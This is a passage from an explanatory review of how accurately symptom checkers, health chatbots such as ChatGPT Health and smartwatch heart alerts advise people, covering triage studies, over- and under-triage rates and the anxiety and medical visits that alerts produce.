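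Letting one red flag override all other answers catches more of these cases, but each added red-flag question also adds a chance of a false alarm. Suppose a checker asks eight such questions, and people with no serious illness mistakenly answer yes to each one 5% of the time. If those errors are independent, about a third of these people will get urgent advice.

Sutaria and colleagues found some sign of this trade-off when they compared four checkers with four general practitioners (GPs). In cases suitable for primary care, the checkers asked 37% of the relevant red-flag questions and the GPs asked 72%. Healthily, whose maker is among the study's listed affiliations, asked the most of any checker (60%) and sent 27% of these cases to emergency care. Symptomate asked the fewest (18%) and sent 11%. But checkers that asked more red-flag questions did not reliably catch more emergencies. Babylon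 asked more than Ada but caught 52% of emergencies, while Ada caught 93%.

### A decade of audits

*Evaluation of symptom checkers for self diagnosis and triage* (Semigran, Linder and colleagues, 2015) became a model for later studies. It tested 23 free checkers on 45 vignettes, divided equally among emergencies, non-emergencies that needed a doctor, and cases suited to self-care. The checkers gave the right advice in 80% of the emergencies, 55% of the non-emergencies that needed a doctor, and 33% of the self-care cases.

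The checkers gave the right advice in 57% of cases overall. They were wrong in 20% of emergencies, where any error means the advice was too mild, and in 67% of self-care cases, where any error means it was too urgent. Individual products' accuracy ranged from 33% to 78%. Telling everyone to see a doctor would have been right in 33% of cases, the same as the lowest-scoring product.

Five years later, *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps* repeated the test with 22 checkers. *Supporting primary care through symptom checking artificial intelligence* reports that the checkers had become slightly less cautious but not substantially more accurate. Five of the 22 had no self-care level, so they could not give the right advice for a minor complaint.

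*Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviewed 19 studies and compared symptom checkers with the people who might use them. The table gives the average share of cases each group got right, with the range between studies in brackets.

| Type of case | Symptom checkers | Language models | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|
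| Emergency | 75% (57–100%) | 67% (50–87%) | 68% (58–79%) |
| Non-emergency, needs a doctor | 70% (55–83%) | 94% (87–100%) | 71% (68–73%) |
| Self-care | 42% (0–74%) | 11% (6–17%) | 36% (25–47%) |

The columns draw on different studies and cases, so small gaps between them mean little. The language models tested were GPT-4 and its contemporaries, which newer chatbots have replaced. Still, laypeople recognised emergencies about as well as the checkers did. They had more trouble deciding when to stay at home. Checkers also differ most on these self-care cases, with scores ranging from none correct to three quarters correct.

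Scores for the same product vary almost as widely. Symptomate's accuracy ranged from 11.5% in one study to 77.8% in another, so a single published score is a weak basis for choosing a checker.

### Over-triage and under-triage in real patients

Studies with real patients are scarce. Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, found only four that met their criteria, all of rule-based tools. Three of the four studies compared the tool's advice with a clinician's, as Önler and colleagues did in Turkey.

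| Tool | Patients compared | Advice too urgent | Advice not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omaolo, Finland | 877 | 29% | 17% |
| Prototype, Canada | 581 | 27% | 2% |
| "Should I see a doctor?", Netherlands | 126 | 8% | 11% |
| Emergency department app, Turkey | 2,274 | 51% | 6% |

The rates are not directly comparable. The Canadian study counted under-triage only if it could have caused harm, and its over-triage figure covers only the 281 patients in emergency departments. Only the Dutch app gave advice that was too mild more often than advice that was too urgent, but the counts were small (14 people against 10).

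The Finnish researchers described 97.6% of Omaolo's advice as safe, even though 17% of it was less urgent than the nurse's. They counted advice as unsafe only if the nurse wanted urgent care and the tool suggested non-urgent care or self-care. That happened to 21 patients, and a review of each case found that safety was not compromised. The definition is reasonable, but the 97.6% figure alone doesn't show how often the tool and the nurse disagreed. Ada, tested in the same study, over-triaged 57% of cases, about twice Omaolo's rate.

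The Turkish app rated so many patients as urgent that it would have given staff little help in ordering the queue. It caught 94% of the patients whom clinicians considered urgent, but its specificity was only 29%. It rated 84% of all patients as urgent, compared with the clinicians' 54%. The study left out patients with unstable vital signs and the 30% whose complaint the app did not cover, so the app's performance in those groups is unknown.

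### What a written case leaves out

Most evidence on accuracy still comes from vignettes. Kopka and Feufel (2026), in *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers*, explain why these represent patients poorly. Clinicians usually write them with the diagnosis already in mind, so the facts are tidier than in a worried person's account. Some describe problems that people would rarely look up, such as recurrent mouth ulcers, which are easy to recognise after the first time.

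The mix of cases also changes the overall score, even when the checkers behave the same way. With the 2015 audit's accuracy for each type of case, overall accuracy would be 45% on a set with 5% emergencies, 45% cases for a doctor and 50% self-care cases. It would be 74% on a set with 80% emergencies, 15% cases for a doctor and 5% self-care cases. To address this problem, *Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes From Nationwide Triage Data* builds vignettes from the records of Germany's medical on-call service.

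A Swedish study shows how much the mix of cases can affect a symptom checker's score. In *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events*, Ilicki, Edman and colleagues (2025) tested a checker on real cases that telephone advisers had got wrong. The researchers, some of whom work for the checker's maker, reported 91% accuracy, with 6% of the advice too mild and 2% too urgent. That is a creditable result on cases that had misled people. But 75% of the trials called for immediate care, so a checker that always answered "immediately" would have scored 75%. No case was suitable for self-care, so the test had little chance of detecting over-triage.

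Results also depend on who enters the symptoms. Sutaria and colleagues had two laypeople enter the same vignettes into each checker. Ada asked one of them 14 of the 77 red-flag questions and the other 27. In the Swedish study, seven doctors entered the symptoms, and even they departed from the written case in 58 of 448 usable trials. The researchers excluded those trials for that reason. The exclusion is fair to the software, because its advice suited the symptoms entered, but a patient who makes the same mistake at home may still get the wrong advice.

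### Whether people act on the advice

A symptom checker can help only if it changes what people would otherwise do. *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 600 people in Germany read a description of a real case and said what they would do. They then saw advice from Ada or from the early 2024 version of ChatGPT, and decided again.

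The share of correct decisions rose from 53% to 65% with Ada but stayed at about 55% with ChatGPT. Ada's benefit came mainly from self-care cases, where correct decisions rose from 13% to 37%, while ChatGPT's advice lowered them from 16% to 8%. Both tools seemed to help people recognise emergencies, but so few participants had an emergency case that chance could explain the improvement. The researchers entered the symptoms themselves, so the trial leaves out any errors that users would make when entering them.

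Surveys of users give very different impressions of how often people follow the advice. In *Factors Influencing the Use of Online Symptom Checkers in the United Kingdom*, 28% of respondents said they always followed it and 60% said they did so most of the time. Marecka and colleagues asked Symptomate users what they intended to do straight after a session:

| Advice | Intended to follow it, questionnaire version | Intended to follow it, chat version |
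|---|---|---|
| Self-care | 62% | 85% |
| Go to an emergency department | 11% | 24% |
| Call an ambulance | 5% | 12% |

Only 6% of questionnaire users and 31% of chat users answered, so the percentages may be far off for users as a whole. No clinician reviewed the cases, so the low figures for emergency advice could mean that people sensibly disregarded false alarms or that they dismissed real emergencies. Over-triage may still distress people who don't act on it. One participant in *Unveiling Usage Patterns and Explaining Usage of Symptom Checker Apps* got advice to go to the emergency room, worried all day and then waited until the next day because the symptoms had eased.

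People may be more willing to act on a nurse's advice. *Observational study of the implementation of telephone advice nursing in Sweden* tracked actual visits for about 163,000 callers. Of those told to seek care within 24 hours, 73% did so, and 84% of those told to wait made no visit for at least three days.

### Visits, calls and ambulances

The best evidence on how symptom checkers affect demand comes from NHS 111, England's advice service for urgent health problems, which added an online checker to its telephone line in 2017 and expanded it rapidly the next year. In *Measuring the impact introducing NHS 111 online had on the NHS 111*, Simpson, Jacques and colleagues (2022) compared monthly figures from 18 areas before and after the checker's introduction. The number of triaged calls should have fallen if the checker had been replacing them, but it changed by only about 1% for every 1,000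 online contacts in a month, with a margin of error from a slight fall to a 3% rise.

Every 1,000 online contacts were associated with about 7% more ambulance recommendations from the telephone and online services combined, and 5% more for emergency departments and primary care. This is almost what one would expect if calls did not fall, since the online recommendations would add to those made by telephone. The rollout left no areas without the checker for comparison, so the increase may have other causes. The study counted recommendations, not the care people received.

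Data from Yorkshire and Humber suggest that the online version may be more cautious than the telephone version. Among contacts that ended in advice to use an ambulance, an emergency department or primary care, the ambulance share was 14.8% online and 12.8% by telephone, even though online users were much younger (1% were aged 75 or over, compared with 14% of callers). The figures come from different years, and the two groups may have had different complaints, so the comparison is only suggestive.

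In April 2024, people completed about 662,000 NHS 111 online sessions, according to *eHealth Literacy and the Use of NHS 111 Online Urgent Care Service*. About 65,000 sessions ended in a recommendation for an ambulance, and only 8% in a recommendation for self-care. If users followed the ambulance advice as rarely as users of Symptomate's questionnaire said they would, it led to about 3,200 ambulance calls that month. If they followed it as often as the Swedish callers whom nurses sent for care, it led to about 47,000.

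Marecka and colleagues cite more favourable results from elsewhere. For example, a Portuguese health insurer reported that its triage service recommended less urgent care to 48% of users who had planned an emergency visit. This could prevent many emergency visits if the advice was right and people followed it. But the figure doesn't measure how many of these users went to hospital anyway or how many needed to.

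## Do health chatbots miss emergencies?

Health chatbots do miss emergencies, but estimates of how often range from about 6% to 52%. The highest figure comes from the first independent test of ChatGPT Health, in early 2026, and rests on only four written cases. When other researchers gave those cases to six other models, 17% to 50% of the advice was too mild, depending on the answer format the models had to use. Chatbots also often recommend a doctor for complaints that people could treat at home. In a trial with 1,298 members of the public, people who used 2024 chatbots chose the right level of care no more often than people who didn't.

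### How a chatbot differs from a symptom checker

The maker of a symptom checker decides which warning signs it covers. In a chatbot conversation, the warning signs covered depend largely on what the user mentions, although the chatbot may ask for more. A user with a headache may never mention a stiff neck if they don't realise it matters.

A chatbot's maker also can't set a numeric alert threshold, as Apple did for its blood pressure alert. Training and hidden instructions can make a chatbot's replies more or less cautious, but so can the user's choice of words. Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, describe two people who sent very similar messages about symptoms of a bleed around the brain. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

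Some chatbots can also read medical records and data from smartwatches. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) announced such a product on 7 January, as a separate space within ChatGPT. OpenAI says early testers had more than 70% of their health conversations elsewhere in ChatGPT. So since the general US launch in July, ChatGPT has been able to use connected health data in any conversation, if the user allows it. At that launch, free users got GPT-5.5 Instant and paying users got GPT-5.6 Sol, both newer than the version researchers tested in early 2026. Ubergizmo's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Health To Mac, Android, And More Platforms* (2026) reports a further expansion in November.

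Several other companies are working on similar products. Samsung has released a trial version of a Health Assistant that uses data from its Galaxy watches (Abdullahi, *OpenAI Makes ChatGPT Health Available to US Adults on Web and iOS*). Microsoft offers Copilot Health. Apple has been more cautious so far. In November 2026, it launched a study and an app with the clinical AI company OpenEvidence to learn how people use conversational health AI and what makes them trust it (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *Apple, OpenEvidence launch conversational health AI study and app*).

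### The Mount Sinai test

Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, published their test of ChatGPT Health in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*, the team wrote 60 cases from 21 medical specialties, and three physicians used guidelines from 56 medical societies to decide how urgent each was. The chatbot had to choose one of four answers: monitor the problem at home, see a doctor in the next few weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

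The researchers ran each case in 16 versions, which gave 960 responses. The versions varied the patient's race and gender, added obstacles such as a lack of insurance or transport, or included someone who downplayed the symptoms.

ChatGPT Health's advice was too mild in 52% of responses to emergencies and too urgent in 65% of responses to non-urgent cases, according to *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, from the American Academy of Family Physicians. The chatbot did better on cases of intermediate urgency. A tendency to give advice from the middle of the scale, such as seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, would produce both kinds of error. ChatGPT Health didn't always do this, since it handled textbook emergencies such as strokes and severe allergic reactions well.

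The model often mentioned a danger in its explanation but failed to account for it in its advice. In one asthma case, it noted early signs of respiratory failure but advised waiting. It had evidently identified the relevant facts but erred in turning them into a recommendation. Such answers may especially mislead readers who skim the explanation and act on the last line.

Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that playing down the symptoms shifted advice towards less urgent care, with an odds ratio of 11.7. That would raise a 10% chance of milder advice to about 57%. A rule-based symptom checker would not have this problem, because it doesn't ask whether other people think the symptoms are serious. The researchers found no significant effect of race, gender or obstacles to care.

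### The four cases behind the 52%

OpenAI argued that the test did not resemble normal use. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that the study tested immediate decisions in a controlled setting, whereas real conversations often include follow-up questions that change the assessment. The company has also said that the product "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment" (Healthcare Brew, 2026). That disclaimer is a weak reply, because OpenAI presents recognising the need for urgent care as a strength of its newer models.

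Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed criticism in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They examined the Mount Sinai team's released data and reran the cases on other models. The emergency department was the only acceptable answer in just four of the 60 cases. Two described an asthma attack and two diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood caused by a lack of insulin. For each condition, one case included measurements such as blood results and the other gave only symptoms and history.

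The 52% is 33 of 64 responses, from 16 versions of each of four cases. It excludes the strokes and allergic reactions that the chatbot handled well. The chatbot's advice was too mild in 28 of the asthma responses (88%) but only five of the ketoacidosis responses (16%).

A physician on Fraile Navarro's team also disagreed that the asthma patient, who could still speak in full sentences after four inhaler doses, clearly needed the emergency department. Three doctors who followed published guidelines had judged that the patient did, so one doctor's disagreement doesn't show that the original label was wrong. But the criticism of the case selection is still valid, because a rate for emergencies in general should not depend so heavily on one disputed condition.

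#### The form of the answer

The Mount Sinai prompt required the chatbot to answer with one of four letters, using only the information in the message and asking no clarifying questions. To see how much these restrictions mattered, Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the cases to GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table shows how often these models under-triaged the four emergencies.

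| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One of four letters | 21% |

The researchers tested these models on only the basic version of each case, without remarks that played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health had under-triaged one of the four basic versions, so the 17% does not show that these models are better.

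The answer format clearly changes the result, as critics argued, but free text made the models look worse on these cases. The same researchers had found the opposite in an earlier experiment with a different asthma case. Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the emergency department in 25 attempts when it had to answer with a letter, but recommended it all 25 times when it answered in its own words. The researchers have since withdrawn their original conclusion that natural conversation generally improves the models' performance.

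Many of the free-text errors were also fairly mild. All of them were recommendations to get care the same day, which were scored as "within 24 to 48 hours". For ketoacidosis without measurements, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones at once, see someone that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not take them. This is much safer than waiting two days. This defence is less convincing for ChatGPT Health, which chose the 24-to-48-hour option itself.

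The six models did poorly on the asthma case without measurements in every format. They chose the emergency department in only 4 of 12 responses to the original prompt and in none of the 12 free-text responses to the rewritten prompt. If the emergency label is right, models from several companies share this failure.

#### Single messages

OpenAI is right that a test of single messages omits an important part of a consultation. Of the free-text responses that Fraile Navarro and colleagues collected, 60% made the level of urgency depend on something the patient still had to check or report, and 37% included at least one direct question, but the test ended before anyone could reply.

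This objection limits what the Mount Sinai result can show about real use, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT Health would have caught the emergencies in a longer conversation. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose a test with scripted patient replies, so that the chatbot can ask its questions before researchers score its advice. They consider this the most important experiment missing from the field, including their own work.

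### Where the conversation loses information

Longer conversations did not help in the Oxford trial by Bean and colleagues, which *Nature Medicine* published in 2026. Between August and October 2024, the researchers recruited 1,298 British adults and asked them to imagine themselves in written scenarios. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever source they would normally use at home, mostly an internet search.

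The models did much better when the researchers gave them the full scenario directly.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, given the full scenario | Named a relevant condition in conversation with a participant | Chose the right level of care, given the full scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 66% | 65% |
| Llama 3 | 99% | 67% | 49% |
| Command R+ | 91% | 73% | 56% |

Participants who used these models named a relevant condition in less than 35% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 45%. The control group chose the right level of care about equally often, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were about 1.8 times as high. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

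On average, the share of cases in which the chatbot mentioned a relevant condition fell from 95% to 69% when participants had to describe the scenario themselves. Participants named a relevant condition in their final answers in less than 35% of cases, so the larger drop came after the chatbot had made its suggestions.

To find out why, the researchers read 30 of the conversations. In 16, the first message left out important information, and in nine of those the participant never added more symptoms. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited the answers they could get. The chatbots made mistakes too. One focused on a minor detail of the message, and another recommended both a partial American phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation.

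Participants also had trouble picking out the relevant suggestions. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were relevant. Among the conditions that participants put in their final answers, the share was only slightly higher, at 39%. A doctor who thinks a headache might be meningitis will normally make clear that this possibility determines what to do next, whereas a chatbot that lists meningitis alongside migraine and tension leaves the user to work that out.

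The trial may overstate the problem, because participants described symptoms they had read about rather than felt. People with a real headache would probably describe it more fully and read the reply more carefully, although fear or pain could have the opposite effect. The models tested are also old. Newer ones may ask better questions and give clearer advice, but higher scores on medical exams would not show that, because Bean and colleagues found that exam scores barely predicted how well people did with a model. Simulated patients were not a good substitute for human participants either. They chose the right level of care in 57% of cases, and their results poorly predicted which scenarios real people would find hard.

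### Over-triage and the advice to see a doctor

Tests of psychiatric cases produced nearly the reverse of the Mount Sinai result. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 112 cases, covering problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis, eating disorders and confusion. They tested nearly all the models in March 2026.

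| Urgency of the case | Right advice | Too urgent | Too mild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine care | 46% | 54% | – |
| Assessment within a week | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| Assessment within 24–48 hours | 52% | 48% | 0% |
| Immediate assessment | 94% | – | 6% |

The models gave advice that was too mild in 23 of 415 responses to emergencies (5.5%, with a margin of error from 2% to 16%), each time recommending assessment within 24 to 48 hours. These responses often stated that the person was deteriorating but justified the delay by the absence of active suicidal intent or violence. The models rated their confidence as high in all 23 responses, as they did in 96% of responses overall, so a user could not have spotted the errors from these ratings.

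Several differences could explain why these models missed far fewer emergencies than ChatGPT Health. Each received a message, typically more than 500 words long, that contained every relevant fact. Few people in a crisis would write such a message. The researchers also tested the underlying models, whereas ChatGPT Health adds its own instructions and safety software. Two of the researchers work for Microsoft, which sells a competing product, though the finding that every chatbot over-triaged reflects poorly on the whole industry.

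The models behaved as if they had a threshold, even though nobody sets a chatbot's threshold directly. They ranked the cases similarly by urgency but differed in how serious a case had to be before they recommended faster care. Those that missed fewer emergencies tended to over-triage more. When the researchers shifted each model's answers by a fixed rule, accuracy improved without increasing the number of missed emergencies. Some of the over-triage therefore seems avoidable, although the researchers tested the rule only on reworded versions of the same cases.

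Instructions can also shift the threshold. Fraile Navarro and colleagues told the models to consider how serious a condition might be separately from how soon the patient needed to be seen. With that instruction, GPT-5.3 Instant reached 90% accuracy on the Mount Sinai cases, the highest in the study, though only in a single run. Longer reasoning didn't clearly help, and both Claude models did slightly worse with extended thinking, mainly because they over-triaged more cases that had no measurements.

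The belief that chatbots always say "see a doctor" for ordinary medical complaints fits older models best. In the review by Kopka and colleagues, GPT-4 and its contemporaries recognised only 11% of self-care cases. The six newer models in the Macquarie University study by Fraile Navarro and colleagues had more balanced errors, with 170 judgements of over-triage and 137 of under-triage in their free-text answers.

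Over-triage still affects far more people than under-triage, because emergencies are rare. Suppose that 1,000 people consult a chatbot, of whom 10 have an emergency and 500 have a minor complaint. At the rates from the Mount Sinai test, the chatbot would give advice that was too mild to about 5 of the 10 people with emergencies, and would tell 325 of the 500 with minor complaints to see a doctor more urgently than necessary. How many of those 325 would go is less certain, because people who used a chatbot in the Oxford trial did not rate their scenarios as significantly more urgent than the control group did.

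### Crisis messages

ChatGPT Health is supposed to direct users at high risk of suicide to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, an American helpline. Users often get this alert without asking for it. The Mount Sinai researchers found that it sometimes appeared in lower-risk cases but was missing when the user described a specific plan for self-harm. Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior author, called the alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk".

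The failure is worrying because a specific plan normally means greater danger. But "inverted" may be too strong a word. Only six of the 60 cases were about mental health, so the researchers had few high-risk and low-risk cases to compare. The finding shows that the safeguard could fail when the danger was greatest, but it is not a reliable estimate of how often it did.

The better results in the psychiatric test don't contradict this finding. A company may display crisis messages using separate software, which a test of the underlying model would not include. The model could then recommend immediate help in its reply while the helpline message failed to appear, or the reverse.

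### Tests of later models

OpenAI's own results suggest that its models have improved. *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) compares GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May, with older models and with physicians who had unlimited time and internet access but no AI. Other physicians reviewed 3,500 responses and found that GPT-5.5 Instant missed warning signs or failed to refer the user to care less often than both the older models and the physicians it was compared with.

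The comparison used representative health conversations, and probably few of those were emergencies. A model could do well on questions about laboratory results and diets and still mishandle an asthma attack. OpenAI also uses the HealthBench benchmark, in which physicians' scoring rules cover "appropriate escalation" along with accuracy, communication and other qualities. A single score combining these qualities could rise even if the model missed as many emergencies as before.

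Newer models have not always been safer in independent tests. Weilnhammer and colleagues compared an older and a newer model from each of four families. The share of psychiatric emergencies that the models recognised rose by 7 percentage points for Claude Sonnet and 4 for Grok, stayed the same for GPT-5 and fell by 4 for Gemini Pro. Only 28 cases were emergencies, so these changes may be due to chance.

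Specialised products can differ more. Weilnhammer and colleagues report that OpenEvidence under-triaged 12.5% of emergencies in the Mount Sinai cases, compared with 52% for ChatGPT Health. All of OpenEvidence's errors were in cases without measurements, where the rate was 25%. The same caution applies because this result comes from the same four cases.

### Watch data and concerns that the user did not raise

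The triage tests provide little evidence of whether a chatbot will volunteer a warning, because the researchers always asked how urgent the case was. The rewritten cases in the Macquarie study, for example, each ended with a question such as whether the person needed to be seen and how soon. Someone who mentions chest pain in passing gives the chatbot no such cue. Weilnhammer and colleagues point out that people with mania or paranoia may not ask for help. They may want to discuss a grand plan or a suspected persecutor, and the chatbot would have to recognise the conversation itself as a symptom.

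A chatbot with access to a user's health data has more chances to give warnings the user didn't ask for. OpenAI gives the example of ChatGPT taking a recent injury into account when helping to plan a family weekend. The same access could let it notice a rising resting heart rate while answering a question about recipes. To test this, researchers could hide a warning sign in the data, ask an unrelated question, and count how often the chatbot mentions the sign. They would also need data from healthy people, to count how often it raises a concern without good reason.

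The closest evidence on how data affect the advice comes from the Mount Sinai cases that included measurements. In the free-text answers to the rewritten cases, the six models were right in 85% of responses when they had measurements and 73% when they did not. When the models had no measurements, the researchers recorded slightly more under-triage than over-triage (103 judgements against 94). When they had measurements, over-triage was more than twice as common as under-triage (76 against 34). More data may therefore help chatbots catch emergencies while shifting their remaining errors towards false alarms.

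Those measurements were vital signs and laboratory results, which are generally more reliable than a watch's estimates. A chatbot that reads watch data can also repeat the watch's errors. For example, it might treat the absence of a blood pressure alert as proof of normal blood pressure. Medical records can be wrong too. OpenAI warns that a medication may stay on the list after the person has stopped taking it.

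Google has tested a health agent designed to work with personal health information. Diaz (2026), in *Google’s health AI agent tops Gemini but carries safety gaps*, reports on a study of the agent in *Nature*. The agent did better than Gemini, Google's general model, on personal health tasks, but 17% of its summaries had safety gaps. That is a reason for caution about such products, but it is not a rate of missed emergencies, because a summary can have a safety gap when no emergency exists.

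## What do health alerts do to the people who receive them?

Health alerts make some people anxious and lead many to see a doctor, but most studies can't show that the alert was the cause. In an American survey of people with atrial fibrillation (AF), about one in five wearable users reported anxiety after irregular-rhythm alerts. In a Mayo Clinic review of 264 patients who sought care after an Apple Watch showed an abnormal pulse, only 11% had received a new heart-rhythm diagnosis that called for action. Other people find the readings reassuring. In a randomised trial, patients who monitored themselves with a watch after treatment for AF had fewer unplanned hospital stays than patients who received standard care.

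### Worry among people with AF

Rosman and colleagues (2024), in *Wearable Devices, Health Care Use, and Psychological Well-Being*, surveyed 172 people with AF at a heart-rhythm clinic in North Carolina and linked their answers to their medical records. Their average age was 73. The 83 who used a wearable, usually an Apple Watch or a Fitbit, monitored their symptoms more than the others did, were more preoccupied with them and had more concerns about their treatment. About 20% of users said irregular-rhythm alerts made them anxious, and a similar share always contacted their doctor about abnormal results. If all 83 users answered, 20% is about 17 people, with a margin of error that runs from 13% to 30%. Alerts for a high or low heart rate left about 15% of users anxious, scared or concerned, according to TechTarget.

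UNC School of Medicine's *Wearable devices can increase health anxiety* describes a study by the university's researchers as the first to show that wearables can "significantly amplify anxiety". A single survey can't show that, because people who already worry about their hearts may be more likely to buy a watch. Suppose watches had no effect on anxiety, 30% of patients were anxious, and 60% of the anxious patients owned a watch, compared with 30% of the others. Then 46% of watch owners would be anxious, compared with 20% of non-owners. Matching users with similar non-users accounts only for traits that researchers have measured, and a clinic's records rarely show how worried someone was before buying a watch.

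Users' own accounts of the alerts are more direct evidence, since people can often tell what frightened them. But an alert may arrive during palpitations, which are frightening on their own, so users may not know which of the two caused their fear.

Rosman has called for randomised trials. Researchers could test whether watches cause anxiety by randomly giving watches to some people and not others, then measuring everyone's anxiety before and after. To test the alerts alone, they would need a different trial in which everyone wore the watch but only a randomly chosen half received notifications. Doctors would have to review the other half's readings so that nobody missed a serious warning.

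### False alerts after a stroke

The Pulsewatch trial randomly assigned stroke survivors aged 50 or over to wear a heart-monitoring patch for 14 days, either alone or with a smartwatch that could report atrial fibrillation. Tran, Filippaios and colleagues (2023) analysed only the watch group in *False Atrial Fibrillation Alerts from Smartwatches*, comparing 10 people who had false alerts with 70 who had no alerts. Their comparison is therefore observational, even though the trial was randomised.

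Anxiety did not rise measurably after false alerts. The anxiety scores of people who received them fell by 1.1 points on a 21-point scale relative to the other group, with a margin of error from a 3.6-point fall to a 1.4-point rise. But their ratings of their own physical health fell by 7.5 points relative to the other group, and their confidence in managing symptoms fell by 8.3 points. Nearly all the decline in physical health ratings was among the five people who had more than two false alerts, one of whom had 13 in two weeks.

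Five people are too few to establish that more alerts do more harm. The alerts may not have caused the harm either, because 11 of the 35 false alerts came from other irregularities, such as extra heartbeats, which can themselves make people feel unwell. Another 19 came from a noisy signal. When the researchers reran the data through a more advanced algorithm, the number of people with false alerts fell from ten to two, so some of this harm may be avoidable.

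*Evaluation of atrial fibrillation using wearable device signals*, a Michigan study, found more anxiety but had no comparison group. It covers 86 participants who contacted the study team about irregular-heartbeat notifications. Of the 76 the team assessed, 34% reported mild anxiety about the notifications and 8% moderate anxiety. Only five of the 86 had atrial fibrillation. Most of the notifications came from a blood pressure cuff, and only four people recalled one from an Apple Watch. People who felt untroubled may have been less likely to get in touch, which would make anxiety look more common than it was.

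Earlier research on screening has a similar gap. Tran and colleagues note that SAFE, a British trial, found no significant difference in anxiety between two ways of screening older people for AF, but its researchers collected no anxiety scores from people who weren't screened.

### The cycle of checking

Worry can lead to repeated checking. Someone feels a flutter, takes an ECG on their watch and is relieved when the result is normal. That relief makes them more likely to check the next time they feel one, but it may not last, because a 30-second recording can't rule out a problem an hour later. An abnormal or inconclusive result increases the worry and often prompts another recording.

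Rosman has described an extreme case, a 70-year-old woman with AF who took 916 ECGs on her watch in a year. According to Digital Trends, she also made 12 visits to clinics and emergency departments. With that many recordings, software that wrongly reported AF 2% of the time would have given her about 18 false reports in the year if her heart had been in normal rhythm every time. The case shows that the cycle can become severe, but not how often it does or whether the watch started it.

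Evidence from a larger group suggests that much checking is reasonable. *Patient-Led Smartwatch ECG Follow-Up Strategy After AF Ablation* (Ahluwalia, Abbass and colleagues, 2026) studied people who used a watch to look for AF after ablation, a procedure that scars small areas of the heart to stop the arrhythmia. When the software could not classify an ECG, patients took another the same day 89% of the time, and the repeat gave a clear result about 69% of the time.

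The 85 patients took roughly 240 ECGs each over the year, about a quarter of the number in Rosman's case, and took fewer as time went on. They noted symptoms with only 4% of their ECGs. Of the recordings it could classify, the software reported AF in 80% of those with symptoms and 20% of those without.

### The Mayo Clinic review

Wyatt, Poole and colleagues (2020), in *Clinical evaluation and diagnostic yield following evaluation of abnormal pulse*, searched the Mayo Clinic's notes from the first four months after the irregular-pulse alert became available for "Apple Watch". They found 264 patients whose watch had shown an abnormal pulse. Doctors newly diagnosed 30 of them (11%) with a rhythm disorder that called for action, including 13 with AF.

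| Test | Patients who had it | Patients tested per new diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ECG | 158 (60%) | 5.3 |
| Longer heart recording | 103 (39%) | 3.4 |
| Chest X-ray | 64 (24%) | 2.1 |
| Ultrasound of the heart | 60 (23%) | 2.0 |
| Chest CT scan | 19 (7%) | 0.6 |

The 11% is not the watch's positive predictive value, although Wyatt and colleagues think the low yield suggests a high rate of false positives. The notes explicitly mentioned an alert for only 41 of the patients, and some of the others may have checked their pulse themselves. Fifty-eight patients already had AF, so an alert could be right without leading to a new diagnosis. Follow-up ended with the four-month study period, which left little time to detect intermittent AF in patients who came in near the end.

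Even among the 41 patients with a documented alert, only six (15%) received a new diagnosis. The 15 of them without symptoms are most like the typical recipient of an unsolicited alert, and one of those 15 received a diagnosis. With so few patients, the true rate for people like them could be anywhere from below 1% to about a third.

The review also can't show how much of the care was extra, because two thirds of the patients had symptoms, such as palpitations or dizziness, and some would have seen a doctor without a watch. A trial could measure the extra care by randomly turning alerts on for some wearers and off for others, then comparing visits, tests and costs between the two groups.

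Wyatt and colleagues had no insurance claims to calculate costs from, but their figures suggest that cost depends on where patients are seen. In the emergency department, 71% of patients had blood tests and 62% had a chest X-ray, compared with 13% and 18% in primary care. Patients in the emergency department probably had more worrying symptoms, so the setting may explain only part of the difference.

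The Apple Heart Study gives a rough idea of what happens outside a large hospital. According to Wyatt and colleagues, 57% of alerted participants said they had sought care from a local provider, and 36% of those were advised to have further tests, which is about one in five of all alerted participants. If the same share applied to the 4.5 million notifications that Johnson and colleagues project worldwide, about 900,000 people would be advised to have further tests.

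### Procedures among wearable users

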